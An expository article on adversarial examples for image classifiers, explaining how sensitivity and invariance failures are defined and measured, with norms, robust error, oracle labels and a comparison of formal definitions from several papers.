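# Sensitivity and invariance adversarial examples: how a classifier's disagreement with human judgement is defined and measured

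## Classifiers, human labels and small perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then measure its accuracy on other labelled pictures not used in training. An adversarial example is, roughly, an input designed to make the classifier get it wrong. When a picture changes, the classifier can fail in two ways. It may change its label when people would not change theirs (a sensitivity failure), or keep its label when people would change theirs (an invariance failure). Most research on adversarial examples concerns sensitivity failures, and most of its measurements rely on an assumption about how much a picture can change before people would label it differently.

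### The classifier, the data and the oracle

The classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns one of C labels. The usual test case is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which every picture has 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, so d = 784 and C = 10. A pixel value of 0 means blank background and 1 means full ink. Pairs (x, y) of a picture and its label come from a data distribution 𝒟, which one can think of as the process that produced the collection, including who wrote the digits and how they were cropped and centred.

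Whether f is right depends on the labelling oracle O, a function that gives any input its true label. For digits, O(x) is what people would call the picture. Most lists of 784 numbers look like grey static and depict no digit, so *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) allows the oracle an extra answer, ⊥, for inputs that have no valid label. For pictures drawn from 𝒟, O(x) equals the label y that came with the picture. The oracle also labels many pictures that 𝒟 would never produce, because a collection like MNIST contains only a tidied-up sample of the digits people can read.

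The oracle need not be a person. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition, but that they make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. Ideally, he says, the oracle would be a machine that is harder to fool. The difference between human judgement and the truth matters for a photograph of an animal, which has a species whatever viewers think, but much less for a scrawled digit, whose correct label depends on little more than how people read it and perhaps what the writer meant.

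### The broad definition

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to fool a model into an incorrect output. In the notation above, it is any input x* that someone creates so that

f(x*) ≠ O(x*).

This definition does not require a small change, or even an original picture. Goodfellow's own example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He counts it as adversarial because he was looking for a strange setting that would defeat the model. He also prefers to require only the intention to fool the model, which is less strict than the formula. If success were part of the definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and could not be used to compare models.

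The broad definition is hard to apply because someone has to supply O(x*) to determine whether x* qualifies, and the inputs of interest are exactly the ones that no one has labelled. Goodfellow calls it slow and expensive to have people label every attack image. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so a training run that altered each one afresh on each of 100 passes would need six million human labels. A human study by Tramèr and colleagues, with 40 people labelling 100 digits each, collected 4,000. Searching for such inputs is also difficult because attack algorithms rely on computing how f responds to tiny changes in each pixel, and no one can compute the same thing for a human reader.

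Researchers start from a picture whose label they know, allow only small changes to it, and give the changed picture the same label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe this as replacing the human with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

### Three ways to measure a change

"Nearby" needs a distance. Let Δ = x* − x be the list of pixel changes. Three measures of its size, called norms, are in common use:

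- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

Adding a short stroke to a digit might change five blank pixels from 0 to 1 and sixteen pixels around them from 0 to 0.5. This edit has ℓ0 = 21, ℓ2 = √(5 × 1² + 16 × 0.5²) = √9 = 3, and ℓ∞ = 1. Shifting every pixel of the picture by 0.1, which a viewer would see as a faint grey haze, gives ℓ0 = 784, ℓ2 = √(784 × 0.1²) = 2.8, and ℓ∞ = 0.1. The two edits are nearly the same size in ℓ2, but the haze is about 37 times larger in ℓ0 and ten times smaller in ℓ∞.

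The table lists these beside three distances that Goodfellow measured on real MNIST digits, excluding the 1s because many look like 7s.

| Difference between two pictures | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short added stroke | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| Faint haze over the whole picture | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| A 4 and a 9, the nearest pair of different digits by ℓ2 | 110 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| A 4 and a 9, the nearest pair of different digits by ℓ∞ | 121 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
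| A 4 and the same 4 under random noise | 784 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In ℓ2 distance, the noisy 4 is further from the clean 4 than a particular 9 is from a particular 4, although the noise leaves the digit a 4. ℓ∞ correctly ranks the noise as the smaller change. Goodfellow argues that a limit on ℓ∞ stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels, and so from erasing or adding a complete stroke. He grants that ℓ0 can work better than ℓ∞ in other examples, and advises mainly against ℓ2.

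Once a norm is fixed, all the inputs within distance ε of x make up the norm ball of radius ε around x.

### Robust error

The standard score for a classifier under attack is its robust error:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr\big[\, f(x+\Delta) \neq y \ \text{ for at least one } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

The probability is over pairs (x, y) drawn from 𝒟. An input x counts as an error if the prediction differs from y at any point in the ball around x. When ε = 0, robust error is the ordinary error rate. If f errs somewhere in the ball for 11 of every 100 digits, its robust error is 11% and its robust accuracy is 89%. Checking every point in a ball is infeasible, so published robust accuracies usually come from running an attack and counting the inputs for which it finds no error, which gives a figure that a better attack can only lower.

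Adversarial training lowers robust error by training on attacked inputs. For each training picture, an algorithm searches the ball for a change that raises the model's loss (the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer), and the training step then teaches the model to give the altered picture its original label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as one problem with two layers, in which the model's parameters θ minimise a loss that the perturbations maximise. Over N training pictures it reads:

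$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

Here L is the loss, δᵢ is the change to the i-th picture, and 𝒮 is the set of permitted changes. The search takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and moves back into the ball whenever a step leaves it. Against the strongest attacks tried, the resulting models kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks.

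Certified robustness relies on a proof that f's prediction is constant over the ball, rather than on an attack's failure to change it. Exact methods determine whether any point in the ball changes the prediction, but they have not scaled to large networks. Conservative methods scale better but sometimes fail to certify a ball that is safe. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) reports an MNIST network with a proven robust error of 5.8% against any attack within its ℓ∞ bound. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of a picture under random noise and take the most common answer. A more lopsided vote gives a larger ℓ2 radius within which that answer provably cannot change. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes,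 was 49% at radius 0.5. These proofs concern only f's predictions and do not involve the oracle.

### The assumption about people

Robust error compares f(x + Δ) with y, the label of the unaltered picture. This makes sense only if people would still label the altered picture y, so the practice assumes that O(x*) = O(x) whenever ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the images in the ball into those that keep the oracle's label and those that flip it. The assumption is that the second set is empty.

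The assumption that people would give every image in the ball the same label is hard to dispute for very small ε. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference below 1/255 of the range. The field's best-known example, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon with high confidence, uses a change of about that size (ε = 0.007). But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which needed a different justification. They argued that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so a shift of a quarter of the range leaves it recognisable as one or the other, and that people read such images without difficulty. This is reasonable, but people can have looked at only some of the images in the ball, and the assumption covers all of them.

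Researchers also have an incentive to increase ε, because a larger ε tests the model on more of the input space. Goodfellow recommends making it as large as possible while preserving classes. His own measurements show that ε = 0.4, a radius for which one MNIST defence has a certificate, does not always preserve them. The closest 4 and 9 in ℓ∞ distance differ by at most 0.76 at any pixel, so the image halfway between them is within 0.38 of both. Copying labels from nearby points would therefore label this image both 4 and 9, but a classifier can return only one label.

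The assumption that small perturbations preserve the human label can also fail visibly. Handwritten 3s and 5s often share a bar at the top and a bowl at the bottom, and differ mainly in whether the short stroke joining them is on the right or the left. Tramèr and colleagues show a real MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 when they change 20 of its 784 pixels, or about 2.6%. This change is within an ℓ0 radius that robustness papers typically report. A classifier that is robust at this radius still labels the changed image 3. Robust error counts that label as correct and would count 5 as an error.

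### From 2013 to 2020

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), though Biggio and colleagues had published similar attacks earlier that year. Given a picture and a wrong label, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network output that label. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They assumed that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". One small MNIST network fell to 0% accuracy under changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, or roughly 1.6 in ℓ2. In one illustration, random noise that left digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, which in hindsight looks like the opposite problem, because the network correctly classified many digits that people could hardly read.

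In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. They argued that such small changes suffice because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear model with n inputs and average weight size m, the method can shift the score by εmn, so tiny changes to 784 pixels can add up to a large change in the score. The method's speed made adversarial training practical, and on MNIST this training cut one type of network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

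The invariance failure was named later. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs whose content changes while the network's response does not. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a larger group that included both researchers contrasted these with "perturbation-based" examples and objected that the single term "adversarial examples" covered several distinct shortcomings, perhaps including some still undiscovered. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues, largely the same group, replaced "perturbation-based" with "sensitivity-based", which is clearer because invariance-based examples are also made by perturbing an input.

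The 2013 meaning is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted perturbation to a real input in order to make the network give a wrong output.

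## The two failure modes and their formal definitions

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a handwritten 3 and someone then alters the picture. People may or may not change what they call it, and the classifier may or may not change its label, which gives four combinations:

| | People still call it 3 | People now call it 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The model still answers 3 | Correct | Invariance failure |
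| The model changes its answer | Sensitivity failure | Correct if the new answer is 5, wrong if it is anything else |

In each of the two failure boxes, only one label changes, either the human's or the model's. Both labels were 3 at the start, so they now differ and the model is wrong. When both labels change, the grid doesn't show whether the model is right, because the new labels may not match (one could be 5 and the other 8). Published definitions of the sensitivity failure differ mainly in how they treat this case.

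The grid has no column for images that people can no longer read as any digit, for which the oracle returns ⊥. A model that must pick one of ten digits has no correct answer for these images, and Tramèr and colleagues do not count it as an invariance failure if the model still outputs 3. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studies this case as a separate kind of failure.

In November 2018 Jacobsen and colleagues named the changes in the two columns. A change Δx to a picture x is a nuisance perturbation if o(x + Δx) = o(x), where o is the oracle, and a semantic perturbation if o(x + Δx) ≠ o(x). Their examples of nuisance perturbations are shifting the picture and covering part of it, though covering does not always qualify, since an 8 with its left edge hidden can look like a 3. The type of perturbation also depends on the picture, because ink that closes the left side of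 a 3 makes it an 8, while the same ink added to an 8 leaves it an 8. In these terms, a sensitivity failure is a changed prediction under a nuisance perturbation, and an invariance failure is an unchanged prediction under a semantic one.

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to directions. A direction is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and safe if moving any distance along it leaves the label unchanged. A short step along an unsafe direction can therefore be a nuisance perturbation. Like semantic perturbations, unsafe directions depend only on the oracle, so they are the same for every model.

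The two failure modes also have names borrowed from statistics. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, September 2018) defined a Type II attack as one that changes the classifier's label but not the oracle's, and a Type I attack as one that changes the oracle's label but not the classifier's. If 3 is the class of interest, a 3 that the model no longer labels 3 is a false negative (a Type II error), and an 8 that the model labels 3 is a false positive (a Type I error). These names depend on the chosen class, because the 8 labelled 3 is also a false negative for class 8.

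### Three pairs of definitions

Three papers by overlapping groups formally define the two failure modes, each in a different way. In the table, x is the reference input and x* is the altered one.

| | November 2018 | March 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference input | Any input | A legitimate test input | A correctly classified input from 𝒟 |
| Sensitivity example | The label changes and is wrong at x* | The output moves by more than δ and the oracle's label stays | The label changes |
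| Invariance example | The output stays and the oracle's label changes | The output stays and the oracle's label changes | The label stays and the oracle's label changes to another valid one |
| Output compared | The label for sensitivity; a layer, the logits or the label for invariance | A layer, the logits or the label for both | The label for both |
| Size of the change | Any | Any | At most ε |
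| Must an algorithm make x* from x? | For sensitivity only | For both | No |

The 2018 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues starts from how a network computes its answer. The computation runs through a series of layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. The last layer produces one score per class (the logits), and the network returns the class with the highest score (the argmax). Write Fᵢ(x) for the numbers at layer i, F(x) for the logits and D(x) for the final label. The pre-image of x at any of these stages is the set of all inputs that give the same result there as x does, and the three sets nest:

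$$\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x^* : F(x^*) = F(x)\} \;\subseteq\; \{x^* : D(x^*) = D(x)\}$$

The order follows because each stage depends only on the one before. If two pictures produce the same numbers at layer i, every later layer receives the same input for both, so their logits match, and so do their labels. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, two pictures can both get the label 3, one with a score of 9 for that class and the other with 4. The paper misprints the second relation by putting the argmax pre-image inside the logit pre-image, which would mean that all pictures with the same label have the same logits.

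Pre-images contain more than x itself because layers discard information. A common operation, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so −2 and −5 become indistinguishable. Other layers shrink the picture by keeping only some of its values. Some of this loss is desirable, because a good digit classifier should give every legible 3 the same label and so put them all in one argmax pre-image. It becomes a fault when a pre-image also contains pictures that people would label differently.

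An invariance-based adversarial example, in the 2018 definition, is an x* ≠ x for which

G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x),

where G can be any layer, the logits or the final label. Because of the nesting, a match at an early layer is the most damaging finding. No later part of the network can tell the two pictures apart, so retraining only the later layers would not help. A match in the label alone is compatible with a large difference in the logits, which the network computed and which happened not to change the winner.

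The 2018 definition of sensitivity adversarial examples (then called "perturbation-based") requires that an algorithm produce x* from x, that the model's label change, D(x*) ≠ D(x), and that the new label be wrong according to the oracle, D(x*) ≠ o(x*). It does not require the oracle's label to stay the same, although the paper's informal explanation a few lines later assumes this.

Jacobsen and colleagues put that requirement into the definition in March 2019. The new sensitivity condition is

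‖G(x*) − G(x)‖ > δ and O(x*) = O(x),

where the attacker chooses the margin δ > 0. Letting G be a hidden layer brings in attacks that aim to disturb a network's internal numbers, which a definition in terms of labels alone would miss. It has an odd side effect. Suppose someone alters a 3 so that its logit for class 3 rises from 6 to 9 and the other logits stay put. The logits have moved by 3, so with δ = 2 this is a perturbation-based adversarial example, although the model still gives the right answer, and with a bigger lead than before. The intended reading is presumably that the attacker sets δ large enough to matter.

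The two 2019 definitions also leave a gap, because an invariance example requires exactly equal outputs and a sensitivity example requires outputs more than δ apart. If people change their label and the logits change slightly, x* is not an invariance example at the logits, but it is one at the label if the winning class stays the same. When G is the label itself, the distance between class numbers is meaningless (mistaking a 3 for an 8 is no greater an error than mistaking it for a 4), so the only sensible reading is that any change of label counts as more than δ.

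Neither of these papers requires the model to be right about x, so their definitions can count an error as a success and a correct answer as a failure. For example, suppose a model wrongly labels a 3 as a 5, and someone alters the image until people also call it a 5. The model's label has stayed the same and the oracle's has changed, so the new image is an invariance example under the 2018 or 2019 wording, even though the model now labels it correctly.

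Tramèr and colleagues closed this loophole in 2020 by starting only from correctly classified inputs. They also dropped the hidden layers, put a limit on the size of the change and added ⊥. For a reference x with f(x) = O(x) = y, their definitions are:

- Sensitivity adversarial example: f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Invariance adversarial example: f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x), O(x*) ≠ ⊥ and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

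Only the invariance definition uses the oracle. A computer can therefore check a candidate sensitivity example by running the model twice and measuring a distance, but a person has to say what the altered picture shows in a candidate invariance example. The paper acknowledges that this brings back the difficulty that led researchers to abandon the broad definition of an adversarial example.

### Where the sensitivity definitions disagree

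Under all three pairs of definitions, an altered 3 that people now call a 5 and the model still calls a 3 is an invariance example. The sensitivity definitions differ. The table applies each one to a 3 that the model originally labels correctly, assuming that an algorithm made the change, that the change is no larger than ε, and that G in the 2019 definition is the final label.

| People's label | Model's label | November 2018 | March 2019 | 2020 |
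|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 → 3 | 3 → 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 → 5 | 3 → 8 | Yes | No | Yes |

When people and the model both switch to 5, the model is right. The 2020 wording still makes the picture a sensitivity adversarial example, because the prediction changed and the picture changed only a little. Tramèr and colleagues state that their definition assumes any change of size ε or less preserves the oracle's label. If this holds, people never switch to 5 within the ball, and the last two rows of the table describe cases that never occur. The two failure modes are then separate, with invariance examples existing only at distances greater than ε. But the paper's main claim is that the assumption fails at commonly used radii, so its definition of sensitivity can count correct predictions as failures in the cases it studies.

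For example, suppose a classifier labels both Goodfellow's 4 and 9 correctly. Any label it gives the picture halfway between them will differ from its label for at least one of the originals. At ε = 0.4, the picture is therefore a sensitivity example even if the classifier gives it the same label that people would.

The opposite problem arises when people call a picture 5 and the model calls it 8. The 2018 definition covers this mistake. Under the 2019 definition, the picture is not a sensitivity example, because the oracle's label changed, or an invariance example, because the model's label changed. It is still an adversarial example in Goodfellow and Papernot's broad sense if someone made it to fool the model.

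Later authors have mostly followed the 2019 version. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) uses the oracle from the 2020 paper and states both conditions explicitly. For a sensitivity example, the model's label differs from y while the oracle's is still y, and for an invariance example, the oracle's label differs from y while the model's is still y. The paper illustrates these with two altered versions of an MNIST 3. People still see the first as a 3, but the model classifies it as a 5; people see the second as an 8, but the model still classifies it as a 3. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a small distance between x and x*, a correct prediction at x, a wrong prediction at x*, and the same true class for both. Its true labelling also assigns the value 0 to irrelevant inputs,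 and both pictures must belong to a relevant class. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, in its summary of the 2020 definitions, also describes sensitivity examples as leaving the oracle's prediction unchanged, a condition that the 2020 text assumes but its formula omits.

Muthukumar and colleagues define only one kind of adversarial perturbation, which leaves the true label unchanged and makes the model wrong. A change that turns a 3 into a 5 therefore cannot be adversarial at that 3, however the model responds, so the definition excludes invariance failures. If the model already misclassifies an image, changing nothing counts as a trivial adversarial perturbation.

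Their account puts the invariance problem into the choice of what to measure. With h for the classifier and h* for the true labelling, standard robust accuracy requires

h(x + δ) = h*(x) for every permitted change δ.

A measure of correctness would require h(x + δ) = h*(x + δ) instead. Learning theorists also treat the two measures as separate quantities. Muthukumar and colleagues describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability and point out that demanding more stability than the task warrants makes a classifier wrong. Robust error follows the 2020 column in the table above.

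### One error, two starting points

Whether an input is a sensitivity example or an invariance example depends on which reference picture one compares it with. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point in 2018 by reaching the same altered input x* from two reference inputs, x₁ and x₂:

| Starting point | Oracle's label on the way to x* | Model's label on the way to x* | Kind of example |
|---|---|---|---|
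| x₁ | Stays the same | Changes | Sensitivity |
| x₂ | Changes | Stays the same | Invariance |

Let x* be the picture that people call 5 and the model calls 8. Let x₁ be another picture that people and the model both call 5. Relative to x₁, x* is a sensitivity example, because the model's label changes to 8 while people's label stays at 5. Now let x₂ be a picture that people and the model both call 8. Relative to x₂, x* is an invariance example, because people's label changes to 5 while the model's label stays at 8. Under the 2019 definitions, x* was neither kind of example relative to the original 3, as the last row of the table shows.

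The same construction works for any misclassified input, as long as the model classifies at least one picture in each of the two classes correctly and the size of the change is unlimited. "Sensitivity" and "invariance" therefore describe pairs of pictures, and one cannot sort a model's mistakes into the two kinds without first choosing a starting picture for each mistake.

Even if every error is of both kinds, the two definitions are useful partly because they lead to different searches. A sensitivity attack starts at a picture and looks for a change that crosses the model's decision boundary (the border between regions with different predictions) without crossing the oracle's. An invariance attack looks for a change that crosses the oracle's boundary while staying on the same side of the model's. The two searches can reach the same errors in principle, but when run from the same set of pictures,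 they will find different ones.

The distance limit can also distinguish the two failure modes for individual inputs, though the result depends on the norm and the radius. Suppose the misread 5 is 0.2 away in ℓ∞ from a correctly classified 5, and 0.6 away from the nearest correctly classified 8. At ε = 0.3 it is a sensitivity example and not an invariance example, because only the 5 is close enough to serve as a reference. With a larger ε it can be both.

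### Why unbounded invariance examples are easy to find

Tramèr and colleagues give a simpler reason for the limit. Without it, an attacker can find an invariance example for a given picture without altering the picture at all. If the picture is a correctly classified 8, the attacker can search the test set for another digit that the model mislabels as an 8. The model's prediction is the same for both pictures but the oracle's label differs, so the second picture meets the definition.

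Unbounded invariance examples would tell us little, because a classifier's ordinary errors produce them in large numbers. Rauter and colleagues report a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits, or about ten mistakes. The test set contains roughly 1,000 examples of each digit, and the model classifies nearly all of them correctly. Each mistake is therefore an unbounded invariance example for about 1,000 reference pictures of the digit the model mistook it for, and the ten together yield about 10,000 pairs.

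Unbounded sensitivity examples are just as easy to find. For a correctly classified 5, any other 5 that the model gets wrong is one. Tramèr and colleagues raise this objection only against invariance examples, presumably because nearly everyone already bounds the size of a sensitivity attack.

The March 2019 definitions require that an algorithm create x* from x, which is meant to exclude such finds. Jacobsen and colleagues say that in the sensitivity definition this condition separates adversarial examples from points that the model misclassifies without any adversary. The condition is reasonable as a description of intent, and it resembles Goodfellow's preference for defining adversarial examples by what the attacker was trying to do. However, it does not formally exclude any points, because it only requires a function from inputs to inputs, and that function could ignore x and return a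 stored misclassified digit.

The triviality objection is much weaker if G is the logits or a hidden layer. A 5 that the model labels 8 will almost never produce the same ten logits as a particular 8, let alone the same values at an earlier layer. Someone has to construct such an image, and finding one provides information that the error rate does not. But the 2018 definition also allows G to be the final label, and the objection applies in full to that version.

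Tang and colleagues' 2018 paper describes Type I attacks, the invariance kind, as much harder than Type II. Adding a little noise to a 3 can change a network's answer, but it will not turn the 3 into a convincing 8. They therefore use a generative model, which turns internal codes into clean pictures, and search for a code whose picture looks like a new class while the attacked classifier keeps its old label. Their claim does not contradict the points above, because this task is harder than the one in their formula, which requires only some x′ with the same prediction as x and a different true label. A misclassified test digit would satisfy the formula, but it would not be an altered version of x, which is what the paper sets out to make.

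A distance limit rules out trivial pairs, but it also rules out some clear errors. If redrawing a 3 as an obvious 8 changes too many pixels, the pair doesn't count, even if the model still answers 3. The examples within the limit are most informative about models claimed to be robust at that same radius, because an unchanged prediction is the stated goal for those models.

### Directions when the outputs are numbers

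The two failures also have a version for small steps, which is useful when the oracle is a formula rather than a person. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) considers a network output N and an oracle output 𝒪 that both vary smoothly with the input. The gradient ∇N lists how fast N changes with each input number, and ∇𝒪 does the same for the oracle. Subtracting from each gradient the part that lies along the other gives two directions:

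$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{inv}} = \nabla\mathcal{O} - (\nabla N \cdot \nabla\mathcal{O})\,\frac{\nabla N}{\|\nabla N\|^2}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{sen}} = \nabla N - (\nabla N \cdot \nabla\mathcal{O})\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{O}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{O}\|^2}$$

A small step along 𝒟_inv changes the oracle's output but not the network's, and a small step along 𝒟_sen does the opposite. For example, suppose an input consists of two numbers. The oracle's output grows equally with both, so ∇𝒪 = (1, 1), but the network uses only the first, so ∇N = (1, 0). This omission causes both failures. Here 𝒟_inv = (0, 1), so raising the second number changes the true answer but not the network's. The other direction is 𝒟_sen = (0.5, −0.5), so raising the first number while lowering the second by the same amount changes the network's answer but not the true one.

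The paper notes that both directions vanish when the gradients are equal. They also vanish when the gradients are exactly opposite. The network's output then falls whenever the oracle's rises, so the network is badly wrong even though neither attack direction exists. This corresponds to the last box of the grid, where both labels change and the model's new answer is still incorrect.

According to the paper, the product ∇N · ∇𝒪 is typically negligible for networks without robust training. The subtraction then removes almost nothing, so 𝒟_sen is nearly the network's gradient. An attacker who follows that gradient, as the fast gradient sign method roughly does, will hardly change the true answer and so has little need to consult the oracle. After robust training, the product may not be negligible, in which case the attacker has to take the oracle into account.

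### Sets that do not depend on the model

Every definition of a failure so far refers to a particular classifier, so the same altered picture can be an invariance example for one model and a correctly handled input for another. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* introduces two sets that depend only on the reference picture, the norm and the radius. If S(x) is the norm ball around x, they are

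$$OI(x) = \{\hat{x} \in S(x) : O(\hat{x}) = O(x)\}, \qquad OS(x) = \{\hat{x} \in S(x) : O(\hat{x}) \neq O(x)\}$$

The oracle-invariant set, OI(x), contains the altered pictures that people would label as before. The oracle-sensitive set, OS(x), contains the ones they would label differently. In these names, "invariant" and "sensitive" describe people's judgement, not the model's. The model's invariance failures can occur only in the oracle-sensitive set, while its sensitivity failures, in the 2019 sense, can occur only in the oracle-invariant set.

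These sets make it possible to state what a good classifier should do throughout the ball. The paper asks for the original label on OI(x), for the oracle's new label on OS(x), and for nothing in particular on pictures to which people cannot assign a label. (By the formula, unreadable pictures would fall into OS(x), so the paper's list of goals has to exempt them separately.) Robust error applies a different standard:

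| Altered picture within ε of x | What the model should answer | What robust error accepts |
|---|---|---|
| People give it the original label | The original label | The original label |
| People give it another label | That other label | The original label |
| People can give it no label | Anything | The original label |

The two standards coincide only if the first row applies to every input in the ball. The second row also includes the picture that people call 5 and the model calls 8, which neither 2019 definition covered. Under this row, a model is wrong whether it keeps its old label or changes to an incorrect new one.

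Because the definitions of the sets don't refer to a model, researchers can label altered pictures once and use them to test any classifier. Tramèr and colleagues do this in their experiments, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label people give a picture, regardless of any model's prediction. Human labels would be too expensive for training, so the 2022 paper generates pictures using methods that should place them in one set or the other.

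## What stands in for the human judge

People have rarely labelled the altered picture x*, so researchers score the classifier's answer against a substitute for the human label O(x*). Whether the answer counts as correct can depend on which substitute they use.

### The label on the other side of the comparison

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions of their day by the label that f(x*) has to match. This can be the classifier's own earlier answer f(x), the true label of the original O(x), or the true label of the altered input O(x*). With B_r(x) for the ball of radius r around x, the choices give three risks:

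$$\text{Prediction change:}\quad \Pr\big[\exists\, x^* \in B_r(x) : f(x^*) \neq f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Corrupted instance:}\quad \Pr\big[\exists\, x^* \in B_r(x) : f(x^*) \neq O(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Error region:}\quad \Pr\big[\exists\, x^* \in B_r(x) : f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)\big]$$

Each is the probability, over inputs x from 𝒟, that the ball contains an x* that breaks the match. Robust error is the corrupted-instance risk. The term "corrupted instance" implies that x* is a damaged copy of x and that the classifier should recover the original label. This describes a smudged 3 fairly well, but it is a poor description of a 3 that someone has redrawn as a 5.

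In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) call the corrupted-instance risk "constant in the ball" and the error-region risk "exact in the ball". These names are easier to remember because a classifier with no constant-in-the-ball error gives the same answer throughout the ball, and one with no exact-in-the-ball error gives the true answer at every point in it.

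Diochnos and colleagues list two assumptions under which all three risks agree. The first, initial correctness, is that f(x) = O(x) for inputs from 𝒟. The second, truth proximity, is that O(x*) = O(x) for every x* in the ball, which is the usual assumption about small perturbations. The constant and exact risks agree under truth proximity alone.

Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which truth proximity fails everywhere. Each input is a string of bits, and the right answer is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. The adversary may flip one bit, which always changes the right answer. The table compares a perfect classifier with a useless one on random strings.

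| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the ones correctly | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always answers "odd" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

By the constant-in-the-ball measure, the classifier that ignores its input is the better of the two.

The definitions also give different results in less contrived tasks. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that output "yes" when all the bits on some list are 1. Suppose the true rule lists two bits, and a classifier has learned a list of twenty that includes those two. On a random string, about ten of the twenty bits are 0, and all of them must flip before the classifier's output changes from "no" to "yes". The paper's formula for the average number of flips needed to change the prediction is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of the learned list, which gives just over ten here. But making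 the classifier wrong takes only about one flip on average. The adversary sets the two bits that matter to 1, so the right answer becomes "yes" while the classifier still outputs "no". This is an invariance failure whenever the classifier started out correct. The classifier fails because its output is too hard to change, but a measure based on changed predictions counts this as ten flips of robustness. According to the paper, a standard learning algorithm called FIND-S produces over-long lists like this for a large set of true rules.

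### Why the exact measure is the less common one

Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version but concede that it needs true labels for inputs outside the collected data. The same requirement makes the broad definition of an adversarial example hard to apply. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis that works with the exact version, notes that researchers have studied it much less.

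Collecting more labelled, unaltered inputs would not solve this, because even unlimited data and computing power can leave the labels of altered inputs undetermined. In an example from the 2019 paper, the first two bits of every string in the data are equal. The true rule could be to output the first bit or to output the second, and both candidates fit every possible training set perfectly. If an adversary flips one of the two bits, the candidates disagree, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Its exact-in-the-ball risks under the two candidates therefore add up to at least 100%, which means at least one of the risks is 50% or more.

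Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, keep the oracle in the definition but use it only to exclude cases. They compare f with a base classifier g, which for vision tasks is the human visual system. A perturbation δ of size at most ε is adversarial if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

Their adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which such a δ exists. A perturbation that changes the true label doesn't count, whatever f outputs.

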